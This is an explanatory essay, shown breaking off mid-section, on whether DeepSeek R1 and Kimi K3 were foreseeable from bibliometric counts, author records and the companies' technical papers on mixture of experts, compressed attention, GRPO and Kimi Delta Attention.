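# How far Chinese AI progress was visible in advance from open publications and state technology strategy

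## The two surprises and what it means to see progress coming

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI, an American company, introduced them to the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, American companies have built the most capable models, and Chinese companies have followed some months behind. The size of this gap matters to the US government, which restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and to investors who fund American data centres on the assumption that the lead will last.

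Two Chinese models have upset these expectations: DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Each company had already published much of the method behind its model. Within days of R1's release, commentators were arguing over whether outsiders should have seen it coming.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, in 2023 as a side project of his hedge fund High-Flyer, which used AI to make trading decisions, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in written steps before it answers), and announced that it performed "on par with OpenAI-o1", OpenAI's reasoning model. Anyone could download R1 and build on it. DeepSeek also sold access to R1 for $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words)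 of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, VentureBeat reported.

A training cost of under $6 million was also reported around the world. Mok traces the figure to DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, a sister model, and notes that it excluded earlier research and the purchase of the chips. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day share sell-off of any American company up to then.

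Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Reuters dated the launch 17 July in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), probably because of time zones. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only a small part of its parameters on each piece of text, in this case 16 "experts" out of 896. Moonshot AI conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed two American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

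K3 startled people because it seemed to trail the leading American models by so little. American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). In April the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. But in a blind comparison, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026).

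### How to measure the distance

The frontier means the most capable AI models publicly known at a given date. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, but some version of it had been available to employees since 24 February, six weeks earlier, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). Any gap calculated from release dates therefore depends partly on how long each company waits before releasing a model.

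R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford's HAI institute and the DigiChina project (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), explains that open-weight models are usually not fully open source because developers rarely share the training data. K3's weights were not yet available on the day the model drew wide attention. Moonshot had promised to release them by 27 July, so the first judgements were based on using the model through Moonshot's own service.

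Many observers expected Chinese developers to stay behind mainly because of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip slowed to comply with the rules, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. Mok writes that the United States closed this loophole a year later. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI called Chinese and open-model companies "compute-poor", reporting that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as Minimax and Zhipu AI, two of the better-known Chinese developers, combined.

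People who say that China is "seven months behind" may mean either a backward-looking or a forward-looking lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier first reached the trailing model's current level. The forward-looking lag is the time the trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier. Measuring either requires a common scale, and the most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks.

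R1 gives a small example of the backward-looking kind. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, it scores 139.3 on the index. In Epoch AI's record of the frontier, OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, scores 136.6, and o1, released on 17 December 2024, scores 142.7. The frontier therefore passed R1's level between those two dates, which puts R1 between one and a little over four months behind when it was released on 20 January 2025. The margins of error for R1 and o1-mini overlap, so even this range is uncertain. For K3, scaling01 made the same calculation from a preliminary score and got 4.4 to 5.3 months.

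Mythos Preview, which scaling01 puts at about 161 on the same index, can be used to estimate the forward-looking lag. If Chinese models keep to their past trend, they will reach 161 around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The 90 per cent range for the lag runs from under nine months to over 14, and does not include uncertainty in the estimated score.

The five-month and 11-month figures describe the same two countries in the same week. They differ so much because the backward-looking figure ignores anything above the trailing model's level. K3 was far below Mythos Preview, but its backward-looking lag would be the same if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview. An official who hears "five months behind" in July and concludes that China will match Mythos Preview by December is mistakenly treating that measurement as a forecast.

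Releases are also sudden partly because developers publish models months apart. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that Chinese developers look one day further behind on every day without a release, and then "catch up" all at once. Epoch AI found that the backward-looking lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14. K3's lag was within that range, near the short end, so anyone who knew only the average had more reason to be surprised.

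### Foreseeable in what sense

In the week of the Nvidia sell-off, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, published *Could've seen it coming*, which argued that the advance was foreseeable from ASPI's own Critical Technology Tracker. The tracker records each country's share of the most cited 10 per cent of papers in a field (its high-impact share), and it showed China well ahead of the United States in machine learning. ASPI added that such research is a leading indicator but not the full picture.

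Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, went further in a column in the Taipei Times in February 2025. He wrote that a Chinese model on a par with American ones "should come as no surprise". Chinese researchers had published their papers, released their software openly and talked freely to American colleagues and journalists, and Beijing had an aggressive policy of self-sufficiency in everything from chipmaking tools to models.

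Unlike the other two, Meinhardt and colleagues distinguished between specialists and the broader American discussion. They wrote that keen analysts had followed DeepSeek from early on and that scientists around the world knew some of its methods, but that the broader discussion "did not see the lab's success coming".

I̶t is possible to accept all three accounts, because they concern different things.

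ASPI and Ferguson wrote about China as a whole, while Meinhardt and colleagues wrote about one company. An outsider might foresee the direction of progress (Chinese models will keep getting closer to the frontier), its level (how capable the best of them will be, and at what cost), its date, or the firm responsible. They can be right about one of these without knowing the others.

For R1, three of the four were public two months early: the firm, the rough level and the direction. In November 2024 DeepSeek put a preview called R1-Lite on the web. *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks, and that DeepSeek planned to release R1 openly. DeepSeek gave no release date. ASPI's tracker showed only the direction.

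K3 is a less clear case. Months of speculation preceded its launch, and trade trackers had expected a model of 2.5 trillion parameters in the third quarter of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews's *What Does the Latest Development from China's Moonshot AI Mean for Competitors?* (2026). Moonshot launched a somewhat larger one in the third week of that quarter. Observers had therefore anticipated the firm and the approximate date, and the debate since has been about whether the model's capability was a surprise. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap*. Ethan Mollick, whom thezvi quotes, thought K3 was "roughly where I would expect on the curve". K3's preliminary ECI score falls on the Chinese trend line,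 which supports Mollick's view, although he, like ASPI and Ferguson, was commenting after the event.

### Hindsight, and four questions to hold against it

People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the classic demonstration is a 1975 paper, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes how five groups of students read the same account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Four groups each heard that a different outcome was the true one, and the fifth heard no outcome. All five then gave the probabilities they would have assigned beforehand. Hearing an outcome raised the probability people gave it, whether or not it had really happened.

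The effect may be weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. That is enough evidence to warn that hindsight may have influenced ASPI's claim and Ferguson's, but not enough to tell how much to adjust them.

Fischhoff also found that knowing the outcome changed which facts people thought relevant, and this matters more for R1. ASPI noted that Tsinghua University ranked second in the world for machine-learning research and that several key DeepSeek researchers had studied there. In January 2025 that looked like a clue to DeepSeek's success, but a year earlier an analyst using the same ranking would have been at least as likely to pick Zhipu AI, whose GLM models Epoch AI credits jointly to the company and Tsinghua.

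Four questions help test such clues. The first is whether the evidence was public beforehand. ASPI's tracker was, since the institute launched it in early 2023 and updated it in August 2024. The trade forecasts of K3 need more care, because ChinaTechNews described them only after the launch, and a forecast counts only from its publication date. Public evidence can also go unread. Liang explained DeepSeek's strategy at length in July 2024, but in a Chinese-language interview with a Chinese technology site.

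Ferguson cites a New York Times headline from July 2024 to the effect that China was closing the gap. The headline was public and correct, but it indicated only the direction of progress, not the level, date or firm. Nobody could have used it to pick out DeepSeek or to prepare for the events of January 2025.

A signal that appears constantly will also appear before a breakthrough, so its presence is weak evidence that the breakthrough was foreseeable. thezvi lists ten occasions between R1 and K3 that might have become another "DeepSeek moment", nine of them Chinese releases and the tenth the reception of OpenAI's GPT-5, and judges that none fundamentally changed the situation. The list is one writer's selection, so it can't provide an error rate, but it does show that impressive Chinese releases repeatedly had no such effect. ASPI's tracker raises a similar worry because it had China ahead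 in 57 of 64 technologies and would have seemed to predict a Chinese success in nearly any of them.

Signs that look clear in hindsight may have been hard to tell from noise at the time. This problem goes back to Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of how the United States could read secret Japanese codes and still be unprepared in December 1941. The book concluded that the warnings lay among many other signals that pointed elsewhere, and that their meaning became plain only after the attack. The practical way to test whether anyone could have recognized such signs in advance is a hindcast, which applies a fixed forecasting method to every candidate, not just the one that turned out to matter, using only what was public before the event.

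As a crude hindcast, suppose an analyst had watched the Chinese start-ups with the highest reputation. Meinhardt and colleagues, citing an article from 9 January 2025, name six that were nicknamed "tigers": Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan AI, StepFun and 01.AI. The list includes the maker of K3, eighteen months early, but the analyst would have had to watch the other five just as closely. It omits DeepSeek, which released R1 eleven days after the article appeared.

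## Publication counts, citations and author records

ASPI based its claim that R1 was foreseeable on counts of research papers. For years before R1, analysts had used such counts, known as bibliometrics, to compare American and Chinese AI research. The results often differ, sometimes even on which country is ahead, because each count depends on choices that most readers never see.

### How analysts build an indicator

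An analyst first has to decide which papers are about AI. The usual method is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) compared this method with a hybrid from the publisher Elsevier that gives keywords different weights, and with a language model trained on the subject labels researchers put on their own papers. The three methods agreed on only 19 per cent of the papers. Among the most cited 1 per cent, they agreed on 32 per cent.

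Changing the database could also make one country appear to overtake another one to three years earlier or later. Web of Science, which ASPI uses, held 48 per cent of the AI papers that Murdick and colleagues identified across three databases, while Microsoft Academic Graph held 90 per cent. When a paper appeared in both, Web of Science usually listed fewer citations.

Next, the analyst assigns each paper to a country. Suppose four authors at Chinese universities and one at an American university write a paper together. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) divides the credit by author, so China gets 0.8 of a paper and the United States 0.2. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, normally credits each country with a full paper. But Murdick and colleagues, who worked at CSET, credited neither country with such joint papers in their 2020 comparison.

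Cady and Etzioni used a cruder rule in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. They treated an institution as American if its website ended in .com or .edu, so the Chinese company Alibaba counted as American. They estimated that this affected under 2 per cent of Chinese papers.

Most analysts count only the most-cited papers, so they have to choose a cut-off. ASPI uses the top 10 per cent of each year's papers. Murdick and colleagues observed that a looser cut-off generally gives China a larger share, so a Chinese lead in the top 10 per cent may disappear in the top 1 per cent.

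### What the counts show

In the tracker's first edition, published 22 months before R1, ASPI (2023) wrote of China's "sometimes stunning lead in high-impact research". After R1, ASPI quoted figures from a larger edition covering two decades, which was published on 28 August 2024 according to ASPI's *Our Reports*. China passed the United States in the yearly number of high-impact machine-learning papers in 2017. From 2019 to 2023 its share was 36.5 per cent, compared with 15.4 per cent for the United States.

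In natural language processing, the field closest to large language models, ASPI put China and the United States almost level, at 24.1 and 24.8 per cent. The top five institutions in machine learning were all Chinese, but in language processing Google ranked ahead of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua.

CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* repeated ASPI's count for 2018–2022 with its own data and, unlike ASPI, found the United States ahead in highly cited papers in both machine learning and language processing. CSET made four changes: it combined six databases (one of them Chinese-language), sorted papers by field instead of by keyword, gave full credit to each country, and ranked citations within whole subject fields. It did not test the changes separately, so its results don't show which of them reversed the order.

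CSET found that China was ahead in highly cited AI research as a whole from 2016, probably because of its strength in parts of AI other than language processing. Murdick and colleagues found that China passed the United States in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not passed it in language processing by 2019.

In August 2024, publication and citation counts did not clearly show which country led in AI. On 26 August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World*, which credited China with more papers but the United States with more citations and greater impact. Two days later, ASPI published the edition that showed China leading in highly cited machine-learning papers.

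Counts of all papers, cited or not, put China's rise much earlier. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, searched the Scopus database for AI keywords and found that China's output matched America's between 2008 and 2009. For each keyword, they also measured how many years China took to publish as many papers as the United States had published in a given year. For instance, American institutions published 75 papers on "neural network" in 1987, and China first passed that number in 1993, a lag of six years. The average lag shrank by about 0.6 years every year and reached zero around the middle of 2011.

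This lag is forward-looking, but it measures the number of papers rather than what anyone could build. Ish and colleagues collected only English-language papers and no citation data. They found 4,365 papers from China when they searched Scopus for "machine learning", and 10,733 when they searched CNKI, a Chinese database, for the equivalent Chinese term.

Hung (2025) found in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* that China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 4.9 per cent in 2000 to 35.9 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.6 to 12.0 per cent. China's share had already reached 28.7 per cent in 2010, nearly twice the American share, but it fell to 17.0 per cent by 2015, when it was barely ahead. A forecast that extended the trend from 2010 would therefore have been wrong for a decade. These shares cover only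 about half of the papers in the database, because the rest have no institution recorded.

China's share of citations also varied with where papers were published. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), part of a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford's HAI institute, reported that China passed the United States in citations of journal papers in 2020, with 20.7 per cent of the world total against 19.8. For conference papers, which attract more citations in AI, the United States had 40.1 per cent and China 11.8. According to MUFG's bank newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026), the 2026 edition of the index found that the two countries together produced most of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024.

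| Measure | Source | When China passed the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | Cady and Etzioni | 2006 |
| English-language papers with AI keywords | Ish and colleagues | 2008–2009 |
| Top 10 per cent, all AI | CSET | 2016 |
| Top 10 per cent, machine learning | ASPI | 2017 |
| Top 10 per cent, machine learning | CSET | Still behind in 2018–2022 |
| Top 1 per cent, all AI | Murdick and colleagues | 2018 |
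| Top 1 per cent, language processing | Murdick and colleagues | Not by 2019 |
| Citations of journal papers | Stanford HAI | 2020 |
| Citations of conference papers | Stanford HAI | Not by 2020 |

### The Allen Institute's projection

In March 2019, Cady and Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, forecast that China would overtake the United States in the most cited half of AI papers that year, in the most cited 10 per cent in early 2020, and in the most cited 1 per cent in 2025. They had analysed over two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018, and they extended straight lines fitted to the last five years of data. In 2018 the United States had 29 per cent of the most cited 10 per cent of papers and China had 26.5 per cent.

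China seems to have overtaken the United States in highly cited AI papers earlier than the Allen Institute had projected. KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* reports a later count in which China passed the United States in the top 10 per cent of papers by citations in 2019. By 2021 it had 7,401 such papers, about 70 per cent more than the United States. For the top 1 per cent, *China publishes 1% more of most-cited scientific papers on AI than others* (Shukla, 2023) reports two Chinese papers for every American one in 2022, three years before the projected crossover in 2025. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 update in which the Allen Institute moved that date up to 2023.

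These later counts used different data, so we can't use them to tell exactly how far off the projection was. By Murdick and colleagues' method, China had already passed the United States in the top 1 per cent in 2018, before Cady and Etzioni published. A forecasting tournament opened a question on the same ratio in 2021, but its organizer, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, cancelled the question because it could no longer get the data.

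Still, the forecast got the direction right and erred on the side of caution. Cady and Etzioni had warned that it might, because citations take years to accumulate and so may understate a rising country's position. It did well as a forecast about papers, but in 2022, when Chinese papers reportedly outnumbered American ones two to one in the top 1 per cent, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT.

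### Whether citations measure quality

One explanation for this mismatch is that Chinese researchers mostly cite one another. In *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, CSET found that highly cited Chinese papers received 35 per cent of their citations from outside China. The number of foreign citations had grown steadily, but American papers still had more. Because China has so many researchers, a Chinese paper can enter the top 10 per cent with less foreign interest than a paper from a small country would need.

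International collaboration also accounts for some of China's highly cited papers. About 17 per cent of its highly cited AI papers in 2021 had American co-authors, according to CSET. Across all fields of science from 2010 to 2022, 33 per cent of China's international collaborations were in the top tenth by citations, compared with 10 per cent of the papers it produced alone, which is the share expected of an average country. These shares are not specific to AI or to recent years, though, and CSET found that much of China's recent gain in AI came from papers without foreign co-authors.

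Counting papers at the most competitive conferences is a stricter test. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 top AI conferences rose from 13 to 31 per cent between 2010 and 2019, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 per cent. Top American papers disproportionately covered transformers, the design behind large language models, and deep reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, while China's disproportionately covered computer vision and its use in surveillance and industry. A total count of AI papers therefore gives research on face recognition the same weight as research on the methods that later produced ChatGPT and R1.

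The objection I̶ find hardest to answer

 is that companies do not publish everything. American AI research is more commercial than Chinese research. In 2019, 19.2 per cent of American peer-reviewed AI papers had an author at a company, while 95.4 per cent of Chinese papers had one at a university, according to Stanford HAI. American companies also lead among those that do publish: The Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Research Surpasses the US in Both Quantity and Quality* put six of them in the top ten for citations.

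Every count omits whatever these companies keep secret. Hung suggests that part of America's decline may come from researchers moving from universities to companies whose work is less likely to reach the database. If so, the American share of papers could fall while American models improve.

Patents show a similar imbalance. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, published in 2026 by SCCEI, a Stanford centre on China's economy, reports that Chinese AI inventors cite American frontier research far more than American inventors cite Chinese frontier research.

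### A hindcast with ASPI's figures

An analyst who assumed that the country with more high-impact machine-learning papers had the best models would have picked China every year from 2017 onwards, and been wrong each time. American companies have had the best models ever since ChatGPT, and even K3 trailed two American models in July 2026.

A weaker rule would be that a country that leads in research reaches the frontier some years later. R1 came a little over seven years after the 2017 crossover. But the delay is 18 years if measured from when China passed the United States in total papers, and five if measured from when China led in the top 10 per cent by KrASIA's count. One country's history isn't enough to tell which delay is right.

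The rule also has to work for places that did not produce a surprise. In Hung's figures, the European Union published more AI papers than the United States in 2010 and 2015, and its share in 2015 was 23.2 per cent against 15.6 per cent. Yet no European company took the lead in language models. The comparison covers all papers, not the most cited ones, but it shows that publication volume gave a clear false alarm.

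An analyst who had looked only at language processing would have done better. ASPI showed the two countries nearly tied in that field, which was reasonable given that their best models were a few months apart. China did not take first place there until the data for 2021–2025, published in 2026, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist. ASPI added a separate category for generative AI in December 2025, with China clearly ahead. That was over ten months too late to anticipate R1, but seven months before K3.

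No one could have identified DeepSeek from these figures. ASPI's data stop at the end of 2023, and DeepSeek published its first paper in January 2024. DeepSeek also released its papers as preprints, while ASPI counts journal and conference publications.

The counts did predict that China would have many people who could understand new methods, reproduce them and add to them. Cady and Etzioni published good evidence of this almost six years before R1. That evidence was enough to reject the idea that Chinese researchers could only make small improvements to other people's work, but it did not show when a competitive model would appear.

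ASPI says its tracker measures the intensity of a country's research, not its current level of technology, and that the data point to its future level. This answers the complaint that China led in papers while America led in models, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because ASPI does not say how far ahead the data point. Research leads may also never turn into leading products. A critic quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* gives the example of advanced aircraft engines, where China ranks first in research, and argues that many high-impact papers do not necessarily bring engineering skill or commercial success.

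### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

After R1, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked for a more direct link between China's research base and DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, they started with the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to January 2025. They found 211 of these people in OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, and traced where each had worked or studied.

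Of the 201 authors with a known institution, 111 (55 per cent) had only been at Chinese institutions, and all but four had been at one at some point. Only 49 had any American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train leading AI researchers largely by itself.

They also dispute the story that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced, comparing them with the people credited on OpenAI's o1 report. The median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each, and the median OpenAI author had 6. The difference is small, and OpenAI's authors had more citations. Their median was 338, against 249 for DeepSeek's, and their average was over four times as high.

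The main weakness is name matching. Many Chinese researchers share a name, and a database can easily merge two people into one. The American institutions in the study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a cancer centre, all unusual workplaces for people who build language models. The study lists Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States. ASPI reported that Liang described the core team as "all local" in 2024, but Zegart and Johnston place half of the most regular authors abroad at some stage.

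Such mistakes would credit authors with foreign experience they never had, so the true share trained only in China may be higher than 55 per cent. The figure could also be too high, because a database of papers would not show that a student had gone abroad if they published nothing there. Most of the team probably did train in China, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, after the surprise. An analyst could have collected much the same data in May 2024, when DeepSeek's second paper listed 156 names, and would probably have found a mostly Chinese-trained team with a few well-known researchers and many short publication records. That finding would have been hard to interpret. Zegart and Johnston compare DeepSeek only with OpenAI, and without the same figures for Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and the other Chinese start-ups, an analyst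 cannot tell whether DeepSeek's team was unusual.

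## Technical papers from DeepSeek and Moonshot before their surprise releases

The contents of DeepSeek's papers were a better clue to its upcoming models than the names of the researchers who wrote them. In 2024 the company published nearly every important method it used to build R1, and Moonshot AI published K3's two main design changes months before releasing the model. A careful reader could have worked out roughly how each company would build its next model, but would have had to guess when it would appear and how good it would be.

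### Mixture of experts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each token separately. In a mixture of experts, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small router scores each expert for the token. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds their outputs.

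Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the numbers it stores, which determine how much memory it needs. Its active parameters are the ones used to process any single token, which determine how much computing that token takes. The name "expert" is a little misleading because it suggests a model trained on its own. Training adjusts the experts together from the start, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

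The mixture-of-experts design was already old when DeepSeek took it up. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues), published on 11 January 2024, made two changes to it. First, it split each expert into smaller ones and used more of them at once. A layer that uses two of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts with eight in use, which takes the same computation but allows over 4.4 billion combinations. Second, it set aside a few shared experts to process every token, so that the others need not all learn the same common operations.

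"DeepSeekMoE: Towards Ultimate Expert Specialization in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models" described a model with 16.4 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion were active for each token. The paper reported that the model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, which uses all its parameters on every token, with about 40 per cent of the computing.

DeepSeek then applied the design to larger models. V2, released in May 2024, had 236 billion total parameters and 21 billion active ones, and V3, released that December, had 671 billion and 37 billion. R1 is the same size as V3 because DeepSeek made it by training V3 further. Moonshot AI also adopted the design, and reports one trillion total and 32 billion active parameters for its K2 model, from July 2025. K3 still has two shared experts in each of its expert layers.

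### Compressed attention memory

A model uses the earlier tokens in a text to process each new one. Each layer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and mixes their values in proportion to how well the keys match. Many units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own keys and values. The layer must therefore store the keys and values of every earlier token for every head. In a long conversation this store becomes very large, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

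DeepSeek's paper on V2, published on 7 May 2024, introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token into one short list of numbers that all the heads share. The model stores only that list and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed. V2 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas ordinary attention with the same 128 heads would store 32,768.

DeepSeek reported that its new model used 93.3 per cent less attention memory than its previous large model and had a maximum output speed 5.76 times as high. Judging from the published dimensions of the two models, the new design alone cut memory by about 82 per cent. DeepSeek got the rest of the reduction by storing each number in about six bits instead of 16.

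The method spread well beyond DeepSeek. codepointer calculates that it takes 1,152 bytes per token per layer in K3, while ordinary attention would take 49,152. A 688-billion-parameter model from a South Korean government project also uses it, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

DeepSeek also wrote in the V2 paper that its next release should perform on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4, a rare statement about its future models. Readers therefore knew what level DeepSeek was aiming for over seven months before V3, though companies often announce such goals and miss them.

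### Group relative policy optimisation

R1 differs from V3 mainly in its extra training by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and rewards the good ones. DeepSeek had published its version of this method, group relative policy optimisation, almost a year before R1's release, in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 5 February 2024).

A raw score is hard to learn from, because a wrong answer to a very hard question is normal and a wrong answer to an easy one is not. The usual method at the time trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. Shao and colleagues dropped this second model. They had the model answer each question many times (64 in their experiments) and compared each answer with the rest of its group. The result, called the advantage, is

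Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the score of answer i, m is the group's mean score and s is its standard deviation.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model gives four answers: 408, 398, 418 and 308. Only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the others less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step.

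If two of the four had been right, the advantages would have been +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones, so a right answer counts for more when it is rare. If all four had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The method therefore works best on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

The gain in *DeepSeekMath* was useful but modest. A model with seven billion parameters raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. When the model answered a question many times, its most common answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one answer was right had not risen. Shao and colleagues concluded that the training had made the model more reliable at finding answers already within its reach, and had probably not given it new abilities.

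A reader who trusted this conclusion would have underestimated R1. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 with the same formula and no worked examples of reasoning, raising its score on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek had started from a much larger model than in *DeepSeekMath*, let it write far longer answers, and replaced the learned scoring model with simple rules, such as checking the final answer. *DeepSeekMath* did not indicate that these changes would matter so much.

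### What was public by the end of 2024

OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reinforcement learning on long written reasoning could work very well, but it did not explain how. The first public sign that DeepSeek was doing something similar was its R1-Lite preview of 20 November. DeepSeek published no paper with the preview, but mentioned in its Chinese announcement that it ran on a smaller base model, which limited what long reasoning could achieve. This strongly suggested that the full R1 would use a larger one.

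Five weeks later, DeepSeek published the larger model, V3. The V3 report of 27 December described the model's architecture, its training with group relative policy optimisation, and an internal R1 model whose written reasoning DeepSeek had used to help train V3. Readers knew, 24 days before R1's release, that it existed and which base model and training formula DeepSeek had probably used for it.

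Few people seem to have made this connection, even in China. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek* that Chinese AI researchers and media rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. Meinhardt and colleagues described the American discussion similarly.

### Kimi Delta Attention

DeepSeek's compressed memory still grows with every token. On 30 October 2025, Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing memory with a fixed-size table. In K3, each head's table has 128 rows and 128 columns, however long the text is.

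For each new token, the layer updates the table as follows:

1. It fades the old contents by multiplying each row by its own number between 0 and 1.
2. It looks up what the table now returns for the new token's key, and removes some or all of it.
3. It writes the new token's value under that key.
4. It reads the table with the token's query to produce the output.

The first three steps make up a single formula:

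Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here S is the table, α holds the fading rates, k and v are the key and value, I is the identity matrix, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old entry to replace. If the table returns 10 for a key after fading, and the new value is 20, the updated table will return 20 with β = 1 and 15 with β = 0.5.

Most of this came from Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method by other researchers that faded the whole table at one rate. Moonshot added a separate rate for each row, so some rows can keep information across a long document while others clear within a few tokens.

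A table of fixed size can't return every detail of a long text exactly, so Moonshot kept some layers of full attention, in the compressed version developed by DeepSeek. *Kimi 线性* (2026), a Chinese translation of the paper, includes the tests used to choose the mix of layers, which compared small models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention gave a perplexity of 5.65, while full attention alone gave 5.77 and a ratio of 15 to one gave 5.82. Equal numbers of the two kinds of layer did almost as well, at 5.66, but ran more slowly.

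Moonshot then trained a model with 48 billion total and three billion active parameters. Zhang and colleagues reported that it beat full attention on all the tasks they evaluated, used up to 75 per cent less attention memory, and produced output up to six times as fast on texts of a million tokens. It needs less memory because three layers in four no longer have a store that grows with the length of the text. With one request at a time, output at a million tokens was only 2.2 times as fast, and the sixfold figure comes from using the freed memory to process more requests together.

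The new design saved less in training, where it reached the same prediction error with about 14 per cent less compute. Moonshot measured this on models with up to 1.7 billion active parameters.

### Attention Residuals

On 16 March 2026, four months before K3, *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a change to how information moves between layers. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer reads. Every earlier output counts equally, so in a deep model each layer's contribution becomes a small part of the total.

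Attention Residuals replace the plain sum of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted one. Each layer compares a learned query with those outputs and gives more weight to closer matches, as attention does between tokens. The outputs differ from token to token, so the weights do too.

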